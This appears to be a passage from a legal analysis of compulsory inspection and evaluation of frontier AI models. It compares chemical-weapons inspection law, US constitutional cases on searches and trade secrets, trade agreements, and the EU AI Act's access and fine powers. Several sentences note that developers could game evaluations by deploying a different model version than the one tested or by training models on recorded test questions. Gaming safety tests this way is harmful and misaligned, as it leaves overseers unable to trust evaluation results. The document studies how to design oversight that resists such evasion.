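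Rotunda also argued that a search program without individual suspicion has to be reasonably effective. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down Georgia's drug tests for political candidates, partly because a drug user could pass by abstaining for a few weeks. Rotunda thought the convention had similar gaps because its inspectors could examine trucks leaving a suspect site but not the boots of private cars. The comparison is imperfect, since the candidates were tested without a warrant and Georgia had shown no real drug problem among them. The objection might be stronger against an AI inspection system, though, if developers could pass by submitting one version of a model and deploying another.

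Congress met some of Rotunda's other concerns. As he had asked, the Act requires warrants and provides a way to claim compensation for stolen trade secrets, although its administrative warrants need less evidence than he wanted. He also opposed suggestions that government contractors should have to waive their Fourth Amendment rights. The U.S. Code now forbids the government to make such a waiver a condition of a contract or benefit for any purpose related to the convention. Brundage and colleagues recommend using procurement to secure AI audits, and a similar clause in an AI statute would limit that approach. The government could still choose to buy only from companies that agreed to testing, but it could not make them give up their constitutional objections to inspection.

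### The difficulty with challenge inspections

An administrative warrant requires that the site be chosen neutrally, but a challenge inspection targets a site because another country suspects it. In 1996 the Justice Department thought that administrative warrants would still be enough for declared plants, but that undeclared sites might require criminal warrants. Congress was stricter and required a criminal warrant whenever the owner does not consent to a challenge inspection.

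Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, examined an earlier bill and predicted that the government would often be unable to show probable cause. They concluded that the need to comply with the Fourth Amendment made these inspections impractical. They also objected that the bill barred courts from issuing injunctions to stop unconstitutional inspections. The inspection rules in the final Act contain no such bar, and the criminal warrant answers most of their constitutional argument. Their practical objection still applies, because an American judge may refuse the warrant if a foreign government's evidence comes from an informant it will not name or a satellite image it will not share.

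The convention leaves some room for this outcome. It requires the inspected state to give the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" about property and searches. The Justice Department concluded that the United States would still be in compliance with the treaty if a judge blocked an inspection. Rotunda read the clause more narrowly, arguing that it covered only certain challenge inspections, that a state could not use it to hide a violation, and that a private company could not invoke it.

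The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice about whether to include a constitutional exception. Without one, the United States could be in breach if a judge refused to let evaluators in. But an exception would allow a state whose constitution strongly protects companies to keep evaluators out lawfully, and other governments might suspect it of using its courts as a pretext.

### Whether foreign inspectors are government agents

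The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and people who act as its agents, but not private or foreign persons acting on their own. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to private railways that tested their staff for drugs under federal rules. The Court applied it even where the rules permitted but did not require the tests, because the government had encouraged the testing and wanted to share the results.

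OPCW inspectors in the United States are more closely tied to the government than those railways were. They need the State Department's authorization to inspect a plant, federal officials escort them, and they enter under a federal warrant if the owner refuses. Rotunda argued that the government cannot give foreign officials a power to search that it does not itself have. For claims over lost property, the Act treats inspectors' actions under the convention as those of the United States. That rule concerns compensation and does not settle the Fourth Amendment question, but it would make it hard for the government to deny that the inspectors act on its behalf.

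An AI developer would probably also keep its constitutional protections if an American agency ordered it to admit an international evaluator, even if every tester were foreign.

### How far the Act reaches into private conduct

The Act also makes it a crime for private persons to possess or use chemical weapons. The Supreme Court limited this ban in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. She repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and door handle, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the Act, whose definition of a chemical weapon is broad enough to cover almost any toxic chemical used to cause harm.

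The Court reversed the conviction. The majority found no clear sign that Congress had meant a law about chemical warfare to cover a local assault, which is normally a matter for the states. Three justices thought the Act did cover Bond's conduct, but that Congress had no power to pass such a law, even to implement a treaty. The majority did not decide the constitutional question, so a 1920 precedent, *Missouri v. Holland*, still supports Congress's power to pass laws that carry out a valid treaty.

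*Bond* would pose little threat to a law about frontier developers. It did not concern inspections, and those developers sell their models across the country, so Congress could regulate them under its power over interstate commerce without relying on a treaty. The case does suggest caution about definitions, because a court might decline to apply a statute covering "any person who develops a dangerous AI system" to a student who modified a small model at home. A statute that specified a computing threshold and the companies above it would make its coverage clearer.

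### Applying the Act to a model behind an API

The 1998 Act provides for inspections of physical places. A warrant must identify a plant, site or other location, and inspectors may examine things "within the premises". A frontier model, however, may run on thousands of chips in several countries, and an evaluator can use it from anywhere. Whether testing a model counts as a search depends on the kind of access the evaluator needs.

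If the public can buy API access, an evaluator that opens an account and submits prompts is probably not conducting a search. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that an undercover officer did not search a shop by entering it and buying magazines on sale to anyone. The company could still close the evaluator's account under its terms of use, but a statute could prohibit the closure without also authorizing inspectors to enter any building.

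If officials took a developer's weights or internal records without consent, inspecting them would clearly be a search. The warrant could name the data centre that stores them or, if the cloud provider there cannot decrypt them, the office from which the developer's staff control them. BIS's rules already allow chemical companies to provide records through remote computer access, so an inspection does not have to take place entirely on site. The warrant would also have to describe the files precisely, because a warrant for "everything related to the model" would resemble the general warrants the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent.

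A subpoena, which orders a company to hand over specified material, would work better for safety reports, incident logs and the results of past tests. American courts usually enforce a regulator's subpoena if it is within the regulator's authority, reasonably definite and relevant to the inquiry. The company can contest it before complying, as *Patel* requires. However, a subpoena normally covers only existing material, so it would not oblige a developer to run new tests or prepare a version of the model without safeguards.

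The evaluator would need the company's active help for that. Inspectors at a chemical plant can require the owner to provide a sample, but filling a bottle is usually easier than preparing and hosting a special version of a model. American courts have sometimes ordered private companies to assist an investigation. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI use devices that recorded the numbers dialled from two lines. The work was simple, the company already used such devices, and the government would pay for the help.

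The limits of this power became an issue in 2016, when the Justice Department obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that no statute allowed a court to make its engineers write such software. The government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the question. A developer ordered to remove a model's safeguards could raise a similar objection, unless Congress had clearly authorized the order by statute.

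The claim that such an order would be forced labour is much weaker. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, which the Supreme Court defined in *United States v. Kozminski* (1988) as work compelled by physical force, legal coercion or the threat of either. The duty to test would fall on the company, and its engineers could resign without breaking the law. Regulators already impose comparable duties. For instance, the Environmental Protection Agency can require chemical manufacturers to test their products and report the results under the Toxic Substances Control Act.

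An AI statute could therefore combine the 1998 Act's inspection rules with an express duty to run a specified version of a model for the evaluator's tests. It could require a test of every model above a computing threshold, which would leave officials little discretion over whom to target. A company could challenge an order before any penalty began. The time limits would have to be longer, because 24 or 96 hours may be enough to check a plant's records but not to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

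A suspected secret model would be harder to investigate. A criminal warrant would require evidence that a particular company had broken the law, and a hidden training run may leave few signs apart from its use of chips and electricity. Congress could make this easier by requiring companies to declare large computing clusters as well as models. Inspectors could then visit declared data centres under administrative warrants, much as they visit declared chemical plants.

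The statute would also have to address export controls. Even when a chemical company consents to an inspection, BIS's rules forbid revealing technology on the U.S. munitions list to the inspectors without government authorization. If the United States controlled the export of a model's weights, or of what the model can do without safeguards, a foreign evaluator would need similar authorization.

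## Trade secrets: pesticide data, tobacco recipes and source code

Even when inspectors have a warrant to enter a company's premises, the government may have to pay for what they learn there. The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If a model's weights and training methods are property, a developer could argue that a compulsory evaluation takes them, and could claim billions of dollars.

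### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit research on its safety. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such research and kept it secret from competitors. A 1978 law allowed the EPA to rely on one company's data in considering a rival's application, and to release most of the safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, and a trial court blocked both practices.

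In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Property rights come from sources outside the Constitution, usually state law, and Missouri, where Monsanto was based, recognized trade secrets as property. As with other property, an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and the secret passes to the trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. The most important part of the right is the power to exclude others, so an owner who reveals the secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property, even if the information is still useful.

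Courts usually decide whether the government has taken property by weighing the character of its action, the economic impact and the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". In *Monsanto* the expectations were decisive, and because Congress had changed the pesticide law twice, the result depended on when Monsanto had filed its data.

| Date of filing | Law at the time | Is later use or disclosure a taking? |
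|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No rule on how the agency could use or disclose safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency could not publish acknowledged trade secrets, or use them for a rival without the owner's consent | Yes, unless the owner receives adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, but most safety data open to the public | No |

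Before 1972, a general criminal statute punished officials who disclosed trade secrets without authorization. The Court did not regard the statute as a promise of confidentiality, because the government might later decide that disclosure was in the public interest. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed on this point and would have treated publication of the pre-1972 data as a taking.

Monsanto knew the terms when it filed its data after 1978. The Court reasoned that there is no taking when a company voluntarily submits data in exchange for a registration, knowing the conditions, as long as those conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The filing was voluntary only in a weak sense, since Monsanto could not sell the product in the United States without it. But Monsanto could have kept the data secret and sold the product only abroad.

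Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using or disclosing even the data filed between 1972 and 1978, because the government may take property for a public purpose and pay afterwards. If a rival relied on the data, Monsanto first had to seek payment from that rival through arbitration. It could then sue the United States for any shortfall under the Tucker Act, which allows claims for compensation against the federal government. A frontier developer would probably also have to submit its model first and claim money later. Compensation would do little to help a developer whose weights had leaked, although the prospect of a huge award might make Congress more careful about who could see them.

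### Tobacco recipes

In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if its health department found that doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general advised that it would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies sued before handing over their lists. They had tried and failed to copy one another's recipes by chemical analysis, and the state did not dispute that publishing the lists would probably end the recipes' secrecy.

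A federal appeals court ruled for the companies by two votes to one in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly*, with the lead opinion by Torruella (2002). The companies had some reasonable expectation of secrecy, and they stood to lose a great deal because brands such as Marlboro were worth billions of dollars. But the character of the state's action decided the case, because Massachusetts would destroy the secrets completely and needed to show only that this might benefit public health.

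Torruella gave two reasons why Monsanto's defeat over its post-1978 data did not decide the tobacco companies' case. Monsanto had already filed its data on known terms, while the tobacco companies were challenging the terms before filing. Monsanto had also received a valuable registration and a period of exclusive use in return, and Torruella did not think permission to keep selling a lawful product was a comparable benefit.

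The companies objected mainly to the publication of their recipes. Texas required similar lists for each brand but prohibited officials from publishing trade secrets, and the companies complied without a lawsuit.

The decision is a limited precedent, partly because the two judges in the majority reasoned differently. Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but thought the expectation of secrecy was enough to decide the case, however strong the state's interest in health. The ruling also binds federal trial courts only in four New England states and Puerto Rico, while most leading American AI developers are in California. The court let an injunction against the law stand, but Torruella noted that this remedy is not normally available and that Massachusetts had failed to object to it.

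The Supreme Court discussed *Monsanto* again in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a federal order that raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The government argued that growers accepted this in exchange for access to the market. The Court disagreed, and described the benefit in *Monsanto* as a licence to sell dangerous chemicals. That supports Torruella's view that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit. However, the government could reply that a model able to help someone make a biological weapon is a dangerous product, as a pesticide is.

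### What the cases mean for AI models

Confidential testing carries the lowest risk of a successful takings claim. If evaluators have a duty of secrecy, the developer can still keep the information from its competitors and the trade secret survives, as the tobacco recipes did in Texas. The evaluators must also avoid using the information to help a rival. In *Monsanto*, the EPA could take property without publishing anything, by using protected data to approve a competitor's product.

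The statute should specify in advance what the evaluator may see and who will receive the results. An absolute promise of secrecy could be expensive, because Monsanto's claim for the 1972–78 data rested on the government's explicit guarantee. If the government might need to warn the public about a dangerous model, the statute should reserve that power from the start.

Giving information to foreign governments is riskier because a developer could struggle to enforce their promises of secrecy, especially if a government supports a competing company. The pesticide law offers a partial solution. It opened most safety data to the American public but prohibited the EPA from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original owner's consent. An AI statute could similarly let all treaty members see an evaluator's conclusions while keeping weights and training methods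 from governments and companies that could use them to build competing models.

Publishing the weights would destroy the secret and would probably be a taking, unless the developer had clearly accepted publication as a condition of a valuable licence. An evaluator has no obvious need to publish them. It could publish a finding that a model gives dangerous help with biology without revealing how the developer built it. The finding might damage the developer's reputation and sales, but that is different from losing a trade secret.

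A company may have to accept a test in exchange for permission to sell a model, but a developer that uses a model only internally seeks no such permission. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organizers access to farms. The Court added that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, but it mainly discussed inspections tied to a permit or licence. Congress could strengthen its position by requiring a licence to train a frontier model, which would extend the exchange to models that are never sold.

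### Secrecy rules for chemical inspectors

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets detailed secrecy rules under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors may ask only for information they need, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. They must remove as little confidential material as possible from the plant, and sensitive plans and photographs can stay there in a locked cabinet. OPCW staff may see confidential information only if their work requires it.

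Staff may not reveal what they learn, even after they leave, and they sign secrecy agreements that last five years after their employment ends. Most frontier models remain competitive for less time than that, though a good training method might stay valuable for longer. A government receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

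The remedies for leaks are weaker. The head of the OPCW can discipline staff who break the rules and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the organization itself is not liable for leaks by its staff. A special commission considers disputes between a member state and the organization, but a company cannot bring a case there itself. Under similar rules, an AI developer would depend on its home state to pursue a complaint.

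Congress filled part of this gap by making the United States liable. A company that loses property through an OPCW inspection can sue the government in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government cannot plead sovereign immunity, its usual protection from lawsuits.

1. The company gives the State Department a year's notice of its claim.
2. During that year, the department seeks redress through diplomacy and other means.
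3. In court, the company must present enough evidence to suggest that an inspector took or revealed its information without authorization.
4. The government must then disprove the claim.

The judges consider, among other things, the information's value and whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The second factor could help an AI developer whose training method soon turned up at a foreign rival, but it would not be conclusive, because researchers at different companies often reach similar ideas independently. A year's delay would also hurt the developer, since a competitor can release several models in that time.

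The United States can try to recover the money from those responsible. If a court holds it liable for an inspector's actions, the inspector faces at least ten years of sanctions, including limits on bank loans and trade. The same sanctions apply to foreign companies that knowingly helped with the leak. A foreign government that did so faces at least five years of sanctions, although the President can waive them for national security reasons.

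Other provisions are meant to prevent leaks. The U.S. Code exempts companies' confidential information from freedom-of-information requests and allows up to five years in prison for officials who wilfully disclose it. These rules extend to OPCW staff, but immunity could prevent prosecution. The terms of ratification therefore provided for withholding American funds if the OPCW refused to waive the immunity of someone who stole business secrets, according to Pillsbury Madison & Sutro, a law firm that advised chemical companies in 1997.

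Even under these rules, the government must release information if it decides that this is in the national interest. It normally has to give the company 30 days' notice and a hearing if the company objects. An AI statute could use the same procedure for safety warnings, with a shorter notice period for emergencies.

Congress also wanted to know whether the protections worked, so the U.S. Code requires the annual report on inspections to name the companies that claim to have lost trade secrets, describe how the losses happened and explain what the government did about them. A similar report on AI evaluations could help show legislators whether developers' fears of leaks were justified.

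### Keeping samples, and models, in the country

When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it attached conditions that bound the President. Clinton (1997) counted 28 conditions and promised to implement them, without giving up any presidential powers over treaties. One condition, as summarized by Vote Smart, a group that tracks politicians' votes, prohibits sending samples collected in the United States to other countries for analysis. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* turned this condition into a statutory ban.

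The ban protects secrets because a laboratory testing a sample for weapons could also discover a commercial ingredient or details of how a company makes its product. But it also makes the inspection less independent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the treaty's supporters called the ban "treaty-breaking". They argued that it weakened confidence in inspections and gave other countries an excuse to impose the same limit.

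For AI, the equivalent would be to keep the weights on the developer's servers. The evaluator would send its tests and receive only the results. This would make theft much harder, but the evaluator would have to trust equipment that the developer controlled. The developer might substitute a safer model, or record the questions and train a later model to pass them. The sealed computing environments described by Scher and Thiergart could address both problems if they became secure enough.

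Testing could also take place at a secure laboratory in the developer's home state. The OPCW has certified laboratories in several countries, including the United States, so even if a country bans the export of samples, the inspected company does not necessarily have to analyse them itself. An AI evaluator could similarly approve a data centre in the developer's country that neither the evaluator nor the developer controlled alone. Moving the weights there would add some risk of theft, but it would give other states more reason to trust the result.

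### Why drug companies opposed biological inspections

The American drug industry was much less willing than chemical companies to accept international inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectorate. In the mid-1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations from some laboratories and factories and allowed international teams to visit them.

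The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the main trade association for large drug companies in the United States, opposed routine visits. It was more willing to accept an investigation based on specific evidence of a violation, with strong protection for business secrets. Companies worried that an inspector could steal a valuable microorganism by taking a few cells, which would then multiply. They also feared that a visit could damage their reputations, because equipment used to make vaccines can also produce weapons, so an innocent plant might look suspicious.

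The draft protocol borrowed many of the chemical convention's protections. Inspectors were to request only necessary information and work as unobtrusively as possible. Supporters of visits could also point out that drug companies already admitted inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration, though those inspectors work for a national regulator under American law, and the protocol would have brought in officials from other countries.

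The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the protocol would not reliably catch violators and would put companies' secrets and the government's defensive research at risk. The negotiations collapsed. Industry opposition probably contributed, but the government also had military reasons, so it is hard to know whether better protection for companies would have saved the agreement.

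AI developers have more in common with the drug companies than with most chemical manufacturers, because a microorganism or a file of model weights can be copied from a very small object, while a chemical plant is difficult to steal. An AI treaty would therefore probably need stricter limits than the chemical convention on what inspectors can take away.

### Article 39 of TRIPS

International trade law also protects secrets, but leaves considerable room for testing. Article 39 of the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) requires members of the World Trade Organization to let owners of trade secrets prevent others from acquiring, using or disclosing them without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Breach of contract and breach of confidence are examples.

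A confidential safety test under a public statute does not fit this description well, because the evaluator does not compete with the developer. A state would have a much weaker case if it passed the weights to one of its own companies.

Article 39 has a separate rule for test data that governments require before they approve certain new drugs and agricultural chemicals. Governments must protect this data from unfair commercial use. They must also keep it secret, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they have taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use. The rule does not cover AI models, but the drafters of an AI treaty could adapt it so that an evaluator could publish a safety warning without letting a competitor exploit the underlying data.

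Only states can bring a case under TRIPS at the World Trade Organization, so a developer would have to persuade its government to complain, or rely on whatever trade-secret law the other state had adopted.

### Source-code clauses and international evaluators

Some newer trade agreements specifically restrict government demands for source code. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars a member from demanding access to the source code of software owned by a person from another member as a condition of importing, selling or using that software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code. Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) contains a similar ban for mass-market software. The CPTPP's members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

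The clauses protect only foreign-owned software, so they would not stop a home state from requiring its own developers to submit their models. They matter when another state tries to make access a condition of selling the model there. For example, Canada could face a claim under the USMCA if it demanded an American developer's source code before allowing the model onto the Canadian market.

Source code is also only part of what an evaluator might want. The term ordinarily means instructions written by programmers, so it would probably exclude a model's weights, although neither agreement settles the point. Testing through an API requires no source code. The clauses are most likely to affect an evaluator that wants to examine the software used to train or run the model.

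The USMCA makes an exception for regulators and courts. A member's "regulatory body" can require source code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, subject to safeguards against unauthorized disclosure. Under the agreement, code provided in this way should not lose its trade secret status.

An international evaluator would have trouble qualifying for this exception because it is not a regulatory body of Canada, Mexico or the United States, even if all three help to run it. A Canadian regulator could demand the code and appoint the evaluator as its technical adviser. This would be more likely to satisfy the exception if the regulator kept control of the code and the evaluator's staff accepted Canadian secrecy rules. But an order covering every new model might not count as a "specific" examination, so the regulator would be safer issuing a separate order for each model.

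The CPTPP has no equivalent exception for regulatory inspections. It allows commercial contracts to provide for access to source code, and it lets governments require software changes needed to comply with the law. Neither provision clearly covers an evaluator's demand to read the code. A government could instead argue that the model is not mass-market software and so falls outside the source-code rule, or invoke the agreement's wider exceptions for public policy and national security. The security exception gives a state considerable freedom to decide what is necessary, but using it for routine tests could encourage other states to use it for weaker reasons.

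An AI treaty could avoid much of this uncertainty by treating the evaluator as a regulatory body of each member. This would work between states that had joined both the AI treaty and the trade agreement, but a trade partner outside the AI treaty would keep its rights, so some governments might also need to amend their trade agreements. That may be politically possible, since in 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in World Trade Organization talks, partly to leave itself more room to regulate technology companies.

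### Leaks, distillation and staff from rival states

Developers have good reasons to fear a leak even if the law promises compensation. A developer cannot delete every copy of leaked weights. A court may be able to estimate lost profits, but money would not undo the damage if a hostile government or criminal group obtained a dangerous model.

An evaluator could also leak valuable information without taking the weights. A competitor could use a model's answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. An engineer who learned why a training run succeeded could take the idea home without copying a file. Secrecy agreements might not deter an engineer whose government wanted the information and would protect them from prosecution.

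This last problem is particularly difficult for an international body. States would want their own nationals on its staff so that they could trust its findings. But the United States might refuse to admit Chinese inspectors to an American laboratory, and China might do the same to Americans. If each country could exclude all its rivals' nationals, fewer secrets would leak, but states would trust the evaluator less.

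Supporters of compulsory testing can reply that most evaluations do not need such extensive access. A tester can measure many dangerous abilities without seeing the weights or learning how the developer trained the model. If the public can already buy access to the model, the evaluator's queries add little to the risk of distillation. The risk is greater for unreleased models and versions without safeguards, but a developer could limit the number of queries and keep the full answers at the test site.

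States could also separate the people who design the tests from those who run them. American and Chinese experts could agree on the questions and scoring, and staff acceptable to the developer's home state could run the test. The other country would receive the scores and enough technical evidence to check that nobody had changed the procedure. This would provide some independent evidence without giving a rival's staff direct access to the model, though it would not reveal every hidden ability.

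These measures address the developers' objections fairly well for API tests and for tests on secure local servers. They are less adequate if inspectors need to copy the weights or study training methods in detail. Before receiving that kind of access, an evaluator should have to explain why a less intrusive test would not be enough.

The law must also stop developers from hiding embarrassing safety results by calling everything a trade secret. The 1972 pesticide law had a useful procedure for this. Companies marked the information they considered secret, and if the EPA disagreed and planned to release it, the companies could ask a federal court to decide. An AI statute could let the evaluator see disputed material immediately, under a duty of secrecy, while a judge decided whether to make it public.

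## The European Union's power to demand access to a model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already allows a supranational body to order private developers to give it access to their models. That body is the European Commission, the EU's executive, which exercises the power through its AI Office. Before the power took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' cooperation, as in its talks with Anthropic over a model called Mythos. Agence Europe quoted Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen as saying that from August, "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory".

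The Act binds companies without implementing legislation because the EU's member states agreed by treaty that its institutions could pass regulations that apply directly to people and businesses. If a company in the EU does not pay a fine from the Commission, national authorities must enforce the Commission's decision after checking only that it is genuine.

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, which have no part in this arrangement, but the rules still apply to them if they offer their models in the EU. According to the European Commission, the rules cover anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether paid or free and wherever the company is based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used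 more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is ten times the limit above which the superintelligence draft would ban training.

### From questions to tests

The European Commission usually starts by asking for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act allows it to request the documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send. The scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

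Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices") reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for not responding. The Act's article on fines does not mention a second request, so the Commission may be able to fine a company without sending one.

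Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The office can check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel. To investigate such a risk, it does not have to suspect a violation or request information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but the board cannot veto the evaluation.

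Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The developer cannot insist on this dialogue to delay the demand. It may still want one, because the Commission can accept the developer's promises to reduce a systemic risk, make them binding and close the matter.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can order an evaluation without a judge's prior approval, and a developer that wants to stop it must go to court. By contrast, an owner who refuses entry under the American chemical weapons law can make the government go to court for a warrant. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the Act's statement that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision. However, a lawsuit suspends the order only if the judges agree.

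### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. Access may include the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

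The Commission must specify in each decision which components it wants to access, by what technical means and by what deadline. It can set a minimum speed and capacity, so a developer could not comply by providing a connection too slow to run thousands of tests. The developer must remove any technical or other constraint that would materially impede the evaluation. Such constraints presumably include limits on the number of queries and contract terms that forbid hostile testing.

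The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. This partly prevents developers from recording the questions when tests run on their own servers, but the Commission would still have to trust the developer's word that the logs were off or use its access to the infrastructure to check.

The table applies these rules to the levels of access an international evaluator might want.

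| Level of access | Basis in EU law | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Named in the Act | Very little |
| API with safeguards off | Covered if the developer's staff have such a version | Whether a developer must create one |
| Internal documents | Article 91 | Whether a particular document is necessary for assessing compliance |
| Weights | Named in the implementing regulation but not in the Act | Whether the EU courts would accept the regulation's reading of the Act |
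| Presence on site | "Internal access" and access to hosting infrastructure | Whether officials may enter a building |

A developer could challenge a demand for its weights by arguing that an implementing regulation cannot add to the law it implements. The Commission has a good reply, because the Act mentions source code only as an example of appropriate means of access, and some tests are impossible without the weights. A demand for a copy of the weights would be harder to justify, because access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" and the Commission could often run the same test on the developer's servers.

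The lack of a clear right of entry is a more serious gap. EU competition law expressly allows Commission officials to search a company's offices. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act contain no such power, so the Commission would probably have to rely on remote access, though it could still fine a developer that concealed a model or a document.

### Outside experts and the protection of secrets

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It can choose them through a public call for applications, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through procurement. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

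An expert must be independent of every AI provider. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement could exclude some of the best candidates, because the most experienced testers have usually worked under contracts with developers. The AI Office discussed the problem with specialists at a workshop, which it describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

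A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection shows "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not qualify, if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Experts must have adequate security measures in place before they start. They are also bound by the EU treaties' duty of professional secrecy, even after their work ends.

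If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require companies to mark their business secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. The Commission may treat anything a company fails to mark or justify as not confidential. If it plans to disclose something the company considers secret, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information. The company may therefore have as little as two weeks to persuade a judge to block the release of a training method, for example. The American chemical weapons law normally provides 30 days' notice.

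The accused developer also has a right to see the evidence, which may include a rival's secrets. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can read the unredacted file but may not show it to their client. If they take a job with that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these lawyers and experts. A company that supplied documents voluntarily is presumed to have accepted these rules, so its documents get no extra secrecy.

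A developer whose secrets leaked could sue the EU for damages, but it would have to prove that the EU committed a sufficiently serious breach of the law and that the breach caused its loss. This is harder than suing under the American chemical weapons law, which can shift the burden of proof to the government.

### Fines, recalls and the right to a defence

Under *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if it ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, disobeys a corrective measure or breaks the Act's other rules for general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, far more than the American penalty for refusing a chemical inspection.

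It is less clear what would happen if the developer paid the fine and still refused access. The Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its list of factors for setting the size of a fine, but it does not set a daily rate or clearly give the Commission power to impose such a payment. The Commission could make a new request and impose a second fine, which the developer would probably challenge as disproportionate.

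The Commission can also take the model off the market. Under *Article 93*, it may ask a developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a developer might hope to avoid this demand by blocking the evaluation. But a restriction, withdrawal or recall must only be "necessary and appropriate", and does not require a completed evaluation. The Commission could argue that a model nobody had been able to test should not stay on the market. The developer would reply that its refusal proved nothing about the model, and a court would have to decide whether a ban was proportionate.

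The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act and evidence of an urgent risk of serious harm. A refusal to give access could be the violation, but it would not be evidence of that risk. The interim power appears only in the implementing regulation, so it too is likely to be litigated.

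Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. It also has the general procedural rights of EU product law, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* notes, so the Commission would normally have to hear the developer before ordering other measures too. On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

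The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Requests for information or access restart this period, up to a total of ten years, plus any time the case spends in court. A developer is therefore unlikely to escape a fine by delaying.

### The first enforcement steps

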